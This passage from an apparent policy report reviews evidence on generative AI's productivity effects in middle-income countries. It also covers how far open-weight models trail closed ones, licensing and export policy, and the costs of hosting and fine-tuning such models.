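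AI tends to help novices catch up when it supplies a tested answer within a set routine, because it gives them what experienced colleagues already know. It tends to widen gaps when it offers many plausible options, because weaker users lack the knowledge to choose well among them. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity.

In the first case, the employer can have that knowledge instead of the worker. The software company had years of recorded chats, a measure of each agent's results and a list of its best staff. The developer could turn these into a tool that newcomers could use after three hours' training. The Kenyan owners had nobody to do this for them. So AI may well narrow gaps between workers inside a well-organised firm while widening gaps between that firm and its competitors.

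None of these studies tested the explanation directly. The support agents and shopkeepers also differed in many other ways, including pay, tasks and the AI model they used. A direct test would randomly give similar owners either open advice or a narrower tool, such as one that uses a shop's sales records to calculate how many extra customers a discount must attract to pay for itself. The loss among Taobao's best agents also shows that a set routine doesn't protect everyone from losses.

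If weaker users lack judgement, teaching them to use the tool should help. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an education experiment in which training and a structured way of working narrowed the differences between users without lowering the average. According to the World Bank, the start-up programme that raised AI adoption by sharing other firms' successes also almost doubled participants' revenues. Ideas about where to use AI may therefore be scarcer than the tools, at least among founders keen enough to join such a programme.

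### Classrooms, clinics and farms

Most public-service trials measure learning or quality of care, and improvements in these may raise output years later, if at all. Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 64th from the bottom.

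*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), by Owen Henkel and colleagues, found a gain of that size in Ghana. Pupils used Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, in addition to their normal lessons. Rori took them through short lessons in a set order and marked their answers. The control group had only normal lessons, so part of the gain may come from the extra hour of maths each week. The study also assigned whole schools to each group, and with only 11 schools, one unusually good head teacher could noticeably affect the result.

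In Edo State, Nigeria, the World Bank ran an after-school programme in which first-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Scores in English alone, the programme's main subject, rose by 0.23. Pupils across the ability range benefited, but those who started with better marks gained more, which fits the pattern for open-ended tools. This trial also tested extra study time and AI together.

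Having access to AI while studying doesn't teach much by itself. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham, in the United Kingdom, studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes. On a test taken without ChatGPT, students who had studied with it did no better than those who could only browse the web, and they had attempted fewer practice questions. Brief advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made no detectable difference. The session was short and took place in a high-income country, but the result is a reason to credit part of the gains in Ghana and Nigeria to the lessons and supervision there.

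In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health published *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of AI that checks the work of skilled staff. The tool read clinicians' notes during a visit and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better, but most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so a difference would be hard to detect. Penda also had to coach its staff and track whether they acted on the warnings. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so an independent trial would be useful.

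*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, by Fiona Burlig and colleagues, reports a trial in Telangana, in southern India, that randomly assigned which of 250 villages received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got better news than expected spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The forecast gave farmers one piece of information, which they already knew how to use. It didn't come from a language model, and the study is evidence for AI-based weather forecasting only if the AI forecasts are at least as accurate and farmers trust them as much.

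According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Several of the Chinese teaching trials are small. In one, 125 medical students at Jinan University spent a week reviewing orthopaedics.

### Productive firms in China

Studies comparing whole firms in China mostly point towards widening gaps. The World Bank cites studies finding that AI raises productivity more in firms that are large or already productive, and in provinces that export more. One of them uses provincial data on AI patents and investment, and finds a significant effect only in provinces with well-developed markets, finance and digital infrastructure. *The sustainability payoff of AI* (Jian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that using AI more intensively raised total factor productivity among firms listed on China's stock exchanges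 between 2011 and 2023.

These results are weaker evidence than the trials, because firms chose whether to use AI. A firm that buys AI may also have just hired a better manager or won a large contract, so comparing its productivity before and after can't fully isolate the effect of AI. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, when AI in a Chinese factory usually meant software that spotted defects or predicted demand. The studies also don't all agree. An analysis of listed Chinese firms found the largest gains among those held back by old hardware or a shortage of skills, while technologically advanced firms in very competitive markets gained little. This result may not apply to most of China's small workshops, which are far less capable than even a listed company with old machines.

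AI may also help people start small firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas of China before and after ChatGPT's release. In areas where more people already had AI skills, about eight more firms opened per quarter than elsewhere. All of the increase came from small firms, and fewer large ones opened. AI may not have caused the increase, because China began lifting its COVID restrictions a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and cities with many AI specialists may have recovered faster for other reasons. Even if AI was the cause, the benefit went to places that already had the skills to use it.

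### Older models and open weights

None of the trials in the table clearly tested a downloadable model. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the GPT model behind the support assistant are closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but it tested its own technology in its own service, so the experiment doesn't show what an outside firm could achieve with the public version.

The trial results still apply partly to open-weight models, because the benefits came from using a model of a certain ability in a certain routine, and who holds the weights makes little difference to a support agent. Today's best downloadable models are much more capable than any model in the table. A Philippine outsourcing firm could now fine-tune one on its best agents' chats and keep those chats on its own machines. It would still need the records and quality measures that made the original assistant work, and under many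 contracts its client would own the records.

The results may understate what current models can do. The support assistant was in use two years before ChatGPT launched, and the Kenyan business assistant had no information about a shop except what the owner typed. A current model can read a photographed page of sales, prompt the owner for what the shop paid for its stock, and calculate whether a discount would lose money. That would bring some open-ended advice closer to a checked answer, and might help the weaker owners most.

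Better models could also reverse some of the gains. When a model can handle most support chats alone, an employer has less reason to train novices to work beside it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms may replace workers instead of hiring more. Repeating an old trial now might also show a smaller effect, because many people in the control group would already use a free chatbot. A government's gain from paying for an AI tool depends on how much better the tool is than what people would otherwise use.

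### Why a gain in a trial need not scale

A tool can speed up one step of a job considerably but barely change the time the whole job takes. On Taobao, identifying the customer's problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. Access to the assistant saved about three seconds on that step and about five on the whole chat. The World Bank's table of AI studies, nearly all from rich countries, lists gains of 6% to 88% on individual tasks, although the 88% comes from a survey of how productive programmers felt. By contrast, a study of 12,000 European firms that the World Bank cites found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% on average.

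If each support agent solves 15% more problems an hour and the number of customers with problems stays the same, a company needs only 87 agents for the work that 100 used to do. Output per worker rises, but the Philippines gains only if the other 13 find work that is at least as productive, or if lower costs bring in enough new contracts to keep them busy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so their study can't show what happened to workers' incomes.

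Some of a firm's gain from AI can also come at its competitors' expense. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments on a shopping platform used mostly by small sellers. Adding AI to different parts of the service raised sales by up to 16.3%, with no detectable effect in some cases. The size of the gain depended on how well the platform already handled that part of the service. Sales rose mainly because a larger share of visitors bought something. Some of those shoppers would otherwise have bought from another site, so total sales would rise by less if every site added the same tools. The same applies when a Kenyan car wash wins customers from a nearby competitor.

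Trials also come with support that is hard to reproduce for millions of people. The Kenyan business assistant took four months to develop, and the owners got regular reminders to use it. Clinicians at Penda had managers who followed up when they ignored the warnings. If a health ministry bought the same software for every clinic without that follow-up, clinicians might ignore the warnings. Trials of a few weeks also can't show whether use fades or whether people improve with practice, as the Taobao agents may have been doing when their use rose over the month. Longer trials would help with this. But the support agents' results came from one employer with good records and simple measures of success, which many middle-income firms lack.

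## How far open-weight models trail, and whether releases will continue

A clinic or call centre that repeated these trials with downloadable weights would be using a model behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from under two months to about ten, mostly because people measure it differently.

### Measuring a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, starts with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty, meaning the ability needed to score 50% on it, and then finds the ability level that best fits each AI model's results. The AI models therefore don't all have to take the same tests.

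Epoch's researchers measured the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the world's leading model was no better. The lag is the time since that date. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out on 18 November 2025, so the closed frontier had passed Kimi's level at least five months earlier.

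A difference of two points is within the margin of error, so Epoch AI's main method treats an open model as level with an older leader unless the leader was significantly better. By that rule the average lag was four months, an estimate generous to open models. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher outright. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

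### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates cover narrower skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for following furniture assembly in photographs.

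| What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|
| Many tests combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Short cyber-security tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated cyber-attacks, mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cyber-security tests combined, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Tests with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

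The two cyber estimates disagree less than they seem to. AISI measures the time between two models' releases, while the October figure counts back from October. The best open model that month was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Its cyber score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so it was roughly four to five months behind when it was announced. A lag counted back from the current date drops whenever a strong open model appears, then grows by a month every month until the next one.

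The gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.3's predecessor GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 30 steps without error in 74% of attempts, compared with 40% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. AISI treats its simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

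Tests with public questions overstate open models' abilities, probably because developers train on similar problems. The estimated lag is four to six months on nine public tests, compared with the table's eight to ten months, which comes from eight tests with mostly private questions. The private estimate may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly.

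Estimates of how far a single model trails can depend on the index used. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. People may also notice a gap in everyday use that test scores don't show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

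Cloutier and colleagues also find that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new phase of AI development. Matching the first "reasoning" model, OpenAI's o1-preview, took 8.5 months, and passing Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the phase of AI agents, took 4.8. But Epoch's average lag has not shrunk. It was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four in early 2026. Both findings can be true because closed models now come out much more often. By the time an open model matches Opus 4.5, Anthropic has released a better model.

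### Closed models that few people can use

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders have been able to test, but developers finish their models before then. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. If researchers dated closed models from their first use inside the company, the lag would grow by weeks or months.

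The wait for open models to match today's best is also longer when unreleased models are counted. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index and that Chinese models will take 8.6 to 11 months from April to reach that level. This longer lag better indicates who leads in research. But a Brazilian firm can choose only among products on sale to it, so the shorter lag behind released models usually matters more, unless its competitors have early access to something better.

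### What is on offer in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but the supply is broader than it was a year ago.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Size or type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, United States | April 2026 | 31 billion weights |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | Just over half the size of Kimi K3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion weights |
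| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | August 2026 | Further training of GLM-5.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October 2026 | About 1 trillion weights |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | Low-cost coding model |

Alibaba's Qwen is a family of many sizes and versions, so it doesn't fit in one row. Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared, and few organisations in middle-income countries own machines that could run it. But Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

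Amazon's Ergo is the newest American open-weight model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Ergo may be a good trade for a firm that needs routine scripts and has a programmer to check them.

### Licences

The licence decides what a user may do with the weights. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Epoch's database also lists DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted. It lists Gemma 4 as open with restrictions on use, and a few older models as open for non-commercial use only.

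Licence terms can loosen or tighten between versions. Epoch lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted and its successor, from January 2026, as unrestricted. Chinese companies may now be tightening their terms. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, reported that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

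A clause like that would probably not affect the Saltillo bracket plant or a health ministry's chatbot. It could affect a large Indian bank, or a company that hosts the model for thousands of small customers and passes the fee on to them. A new licence normally covers only the new release, so users can keep using an older version under its original terms.

### Why companies publish weights, and why they might stop

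Publishing weights can help a company win users from better-known rivals, as well as sell cloud computing. The Chinese search company Baidu had pursued a closed strategy but began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models after DeepSeek's success, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

These motives can fade once a company has the users. Meta built its reputation among developers on Llama, the open-weight family behind Latam-GPT and Kenya's PROMPTS. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. The Kenyan team can keep running its adapted Llama, but if Meta releases no better open-weight model, the team will have to adapt one from another family to improve the service. Alibaba already releases some Qwen models openly and keeps larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers.

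A second weakness is financial. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help to cover. If that support ended, developers would have to charge more or publish less. Competition gives users some protection, because a company that closes its models loses users to competitors that keep theirs open. Amazon's entry and Mistral's continued releases strengthen this protection, though for now the alternatives to Chinese models are weaker.

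Some of the supply may also depend on American models. The committees say Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models and train on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has made similar accusations. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. If it helps a lot and American companies block it, open models will keep appearing but fall further behind.

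If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models tomorrow, existing copies would keep working, but a four-month lag behind the frontier would grow to sixteen months within a year. The loss would be gradual, unlike the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June.

### Beijing's policy

China's government has good reasons to want Chinese models used abroad. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference that opened the World AI Co-operation Organization. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction without models that people around the world admire.

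The same government also worries about giving away too much. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open tools would only file a notice, while the state would keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or bar their public release.

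On 16 October, China formally proposed banning or restricting the export of 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). An account linked to Chinese state television later said the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or direct software connections (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

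This works against middle-income countries, because the weights, which a user can keep, come under state oversight, while the online service, which the supplier can cut off or reprice, stays freely available. So far the oversight has been light. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed a registration that lets them publish models openly and license them abroad, and the account told companies to carry on with business as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). But a registration requirement gives officials a way to block releases, and they are most likely to use it on the strongest models.

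### Washington's policy

Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairs want an American alternative, and concede that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. If these efforts succeed, developers everywhere will have more open models to choose from.

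The chairs also use their report to argue for barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is only partly right, because a carrier needed Huawei for spare parts and updates, while a downloaded model runs without its maker. The chairs are more convincing when they say that models are hard to trace once someone has adapted them, renamed them and built them into other products.

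American rules could reach beyond the United States. Contracts with American customers might forbid a Mexican parts maker or an Indian software firm from using Chinese models, much as confidentiality clauses already limit the use of outside computers. Such restrictions would matter more to exporters than to clinics or schools.

### Limits on the newest closed models

Closed models are becoming less dependable for foreigners too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. In July it was still available only to some trusted American organisations. Google gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before releasing it to the public. The White House now has a voluntary review of some closed frontier models for cyber risk, which doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI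 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber-attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their main concern is misuse. But their finding means that a security team in Nairobi or São Paulo could download a model with some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a small group of users. When closed developers hold models back, ordinary users face a shorter lag, even if open developers make no extra progress.

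### What developers choose

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Jane Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because of cost and control rather than loyalty. Sunflower, a Ugandan model for several local languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's Gemma, whose small versions cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and fit on phones. They also handle speech, which helps people who read little.

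That is one developer's case, but it shows that switching is possible and that a small American model can beat the alternatives when it suits the job. Worldwide, Google's models have 83,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the second-largest number and a little over half of Qwen's total.

Evidence from Latin America and Asia is thinner and mostly consists of single cases such as Latam-GPT. American companies give similar reasons to African ones for adopting open-weight models, which suggests that the motives are general. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that price, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance drove adoption. Some AI researchers kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks because it was fast and nobody could change the model while they were using it, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). A small software company that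 has spent months testing a model on Swahili may value that stability even more.

### When a few months matter

The lag hardly matters for the uses that researchers have tested in middle-income countries, because open models now score higher on general ability than the models used in those tests. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, whose November 2024 version scores about 129 on Epoch's index, and the Kenyan business assistant used GPT-4, which scores between 122 and 126 depending on the version. DeepSeek published a model that scores 133 in December 2024, and Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. The index doesn't measure Swahili or usefulness in patient care, so a clinic would still need to test an open model before relying on it.

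The lag is also small compared with the other delays in this report. If frontier productivity grows by 4% a year, a country whose methods are ten months old is about 3% below the frontier. The countries in the illustration of Nelson and Phelps's equation were 33% to 67% below it, and immediate access to every new closed model would leave almost all of that gap. Adapting a model usually adds more delay than waiting for its release. A team can't start fine-tuning a model on local languages until it has the weights, and by the time it finishes, a better model is often available.

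A lag of a few months matters more when users face attackers or competitors. A bank's security staff need tools as good as the attackers', and a software exporter in Bengaluru bids against firms that may be using the best coding agents on sale. The lag also matters for long tasks with little supervision, where small differences in reliability add up. When Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, such as data analysis and short research reports, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. The best closed models did better, though none was reliable enough to replace staff. A software exporter can rent a closed model for its hardest work and use open-weight models for the rest, as long as its systems let it switch between them.

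## What it costs to run and adapt an open-weight model

The weights of an open model are free to download, but somebody has to pay for a machine that can run them. The cost of each answer depends on the size of the model and how much of the day the machine is busy. Few organisations in middle-income countries can keep a large AI server busy, so most will find it cheaper to buy answers from a cloud company that runs the same model for thousands of customers.

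### How much memory a model needs

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), works quickly only with numbers in its own fast memory. The chips in a server therefore need enough memory between them for all the model's weights:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Engineers often store each weight in 16 bits, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on what AI costs companies, assumes the same. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the memory needed by three-quarters and usually loses a little accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion weights needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs 1,400 gigabytes. That is more than the 1,128 gigabytes in a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each, about what NVIDIA's H200 offers.

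Kimi K3 needs more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory in practice because Moonshot left some parts of the model unrounded, according to *Kimi K3*, a reference page from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI chips. vLLM is a free program that runs open models. Its instructions, also titled *Kimi K3*, give a minimum of eight GB300 chips, each with about twice the memory of an H200, and recommend several servers for real traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

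The chips also need memory for the text of every conversation in progress. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the download page for a cut-down version of an earlier Moonshot model, reports that the full model takes up about 555 of the 564 gigabytes on four H200 chips, which leaves almost nothing for users' text. The cut-down version takes up 422 gigabytes, leaving about 140, but its makers advise anyone with a bigger machine to use the full model because it gives better answers.

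Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, under 4%, for each token it processes, so it needs the memory of a huge model but the computing power of a much smaller one. A single user has to pay for all that memory and leaves most of the computing power idle, while a cloud company can use the same memory to serve many users at once.

### The price of a token

Companies sell AI by the million tokens, or word fragments. For someone who runs a server, the cost is:

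cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ (tokens per hour at full speed × share of time in use) × 1,000,000

If a server costs $40 an hour and can process 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $7 when it is busy 80% of the time and about $56 when it is busy 10% of the time.

Real prices and speeds show the same pattern. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median advertised rent for the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November, or about $44 an hour for eight. That is probably too low for NVIDIA's B300, because the median also covers cheaper cards. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists 4,051 tokens a second per B300 chip for Kimi K3 on a coding agent's work. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), a small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 8 billion weights, writes about 3,000 tokens a second on one older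 A100 chip rented at $2.50 an hour.

| Model and server | Full speed, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, 80% busy | 10% busy | 1% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $40 an hour | 2,000 | $6.94 | $55.56 | $556 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300 chips | 32,400 | $0.47 | $3.74 | $37 |
| Qwen, 8 billion weights, on one A100 | 3,000 | $0.29 | $2.31 | $23 |

The Kimi K3 figures look low because they count every token the model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent mostly rereads text the server has already stored. The Qwen figures count only the tokens the model writes, which take far more computation.

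An office that used its server at full speed throughout a 40-hour week would keep it busy only 24% of the time. A cloud company can fill the other hours with customers elsewhere. It also handles many requests at once, which matters just as much for cost. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.057 per million tokens when a large NVIDIA system handles about 9,900 requests at once, and $0.989 when it handles about 41, although each user gets a faster reply in the second case.

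The largest companies also pay much less for their chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in July that owning an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, costs them $1.17 an hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rent in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, and an index of actual deals was at $2.74. At those rates, a firm in Nairobi that rents an H100 pays two to three times what it costs Google or Microsoft to own one.

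### Buying the same model from a host

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens that Kimi K3 reads, $0.30 per million that it rereads from a stored copy and $15 per million that it writes. An agent fixing a fault in a company's software might start with 10,000 tokens and take 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, including 500 that the agent writes. Because it reads everything so far before each step, it would read 2.95 million tokens in total, nearly all from the stored copy, and the job would cost about $1.55.

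At that price, an hour's rent on the eight-chip server would pay for about 28 such jobs. The server could do about 39 an hour at full speed, so it would have to average about 72% of that, day and night, to match Moonshot's price. Few organisations outside the largest banks, telephone companies and outsourcing firms could keep it that busy.

For small models, hosted access is cheaper still. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) reports that SambaNova, an American chip and cloud company, charged $0.20 per million tokens generated by a model with 8 billion weights, although the paper initially assumed that self-hosting would generally cost less. Renting an A100 to run the Qwen model costs $0.23 per million tokens even if the chip runs constantly.

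The main financial benefit of open weights for most users is therefore competition between hosts. Anthropic's prices for its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also $3 and $15, so the strongest open model isn't necessarily cheaper. But Morph lists an estimated computing cost of about $0.15 per million tokens for Kimi K3 on a busy chip, against roughly $0.52 at Moonshot's prices for the 50-step job. A rival with enough customers therefore has plenty of room to charge less, if Moonshot's licence lets it sell the model. Other companies can't offer Claude at a lower price without Anthropic's permission.

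### When running your own makes sense

Self-hosting can save money at high volumes. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) compares the cost of running Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, with the list prices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-hosting becomes cheaper at about 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or 130,000 to 170,000 a day. The threshold would be higher if the comparison included discounts on the closed models or the price of a hosted open model.

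An outsourcing firm in the Philippines could pass that threshold. If it gave 1,600 support agents an AI assistant, with a third of them on shift at any time and each agent on shift getting 20 suggestions an hour, the server would receive about three requests a second.

The health ministry's chatbot would cost much less to run through a paid service than on a rented graphics card. If it answered 10,000 questions a day, about one every nine seconds, and for each one read 1,500 tokens of question and medical guidelines and wrote 300, the bill would be about $380 a month at SambaNova's price for a model with 70 billion weights ($0.60 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written). The same model fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card, which typically rented for $1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Renting one would cost about $1,060 a month,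 or twice that with a spare.

The extra $700 to $1,700 a month is a large proportional increase but a small sum, and many ministries would reasonably pay it for more control over the service. Staff to maintain the server could easily cost more than the server.

A firm that buys its own hardware still needs to use it heavily to recover the cost. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that a small firm processing a million tokens a day would take about 24 years to recover the price of an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming graphics card. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take about ten months.

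Larger models require more upfront spending on hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) prices a server for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, at $240,000. It assumes the server runs at full speed for about 176 hours a month, roughly every working hour. Spread over three years, the hardware alone would cost about $13 per million tokens. Newer chips and software are faster, but an organisation that buys a server is counting on using it heavily for years, even as better ones appear.

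The bracket plant near Saltillo has no financial reason to self-host. Its six reports a week might use 120,000 tokens, which would cost under $2 even at Moonshot's highest rate. The reason to buy a graphics card is the carmaker's ban on sending defect data outside.

### The cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a small model costs little because the job is short. The Saltillo plant has about 3,000 past reports. At 2,000 tokens each, they total 6 million tokens, so three training passes process 18 million. If the rented A100 trains at 1,000 tokens a second, the job takes five hours and costs $12.50. The plant would probably repeat it several times before the results were good, and a week of an engineer's time to clean up the old reports would cost far more than renting the chip.

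*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* tests how much such training can save. Companies often give a large model long instructions for a routine, such as handling a customer's request, and pay for it to read them in every conversation. The researchers trained the small Qwen model to follow the routine without the instructions. The training paid for itself within 500 conversations for every routine they tested. Spread over 10,000 conversations, it cost less than a cent per conversation, which implies a one-off cost below $100. The researchers assumed that the chip is busy when they calculated these savings.

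Fine-tuning can add a hidden hosting cost. A cloud company can offer low prices because many customers share one copy of a model, but a fine-tuned model has only one customer, who may have to rent a whole server for it. A common solution is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. The host keeps one copy of the model in memory and applies each customer's adapter when that customer sends a request. A small firm that wants to fine-tune should therefore check whether its host accepts adapters before choosing a model.

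Fine-tuning Kimi K3 is far more expensive. Even training an adapter would require enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, and retraining all its weights would take several times as much memory. Cheap experiments are possible only with models that fit on one or two cards, and most local adaptation is likely to use these smaller models.

### Where the chips are

AI computing is far more concentrated than AI use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, collects several estimates. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. The survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips for rent in 30 of them. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips.

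According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. India produces about a fifth of the world's data but has about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS. New construction won't correct this imbalance soon, since the United States had about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025.

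For ordinary chat, the shortage of local chips hardly matters, because a user in Mombasa can get an answer from a chip in Frankfurt with only a fraction of a second of added delay. It matters more to a bank whose regulator requires it to keep customer records in the country. The bank may find no local host and would then have to run its own server. Local hosts may also charge more than hosts in Virginia for the same model, because they have fewer potential customers to keep their machines busy.

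### Chip export rules

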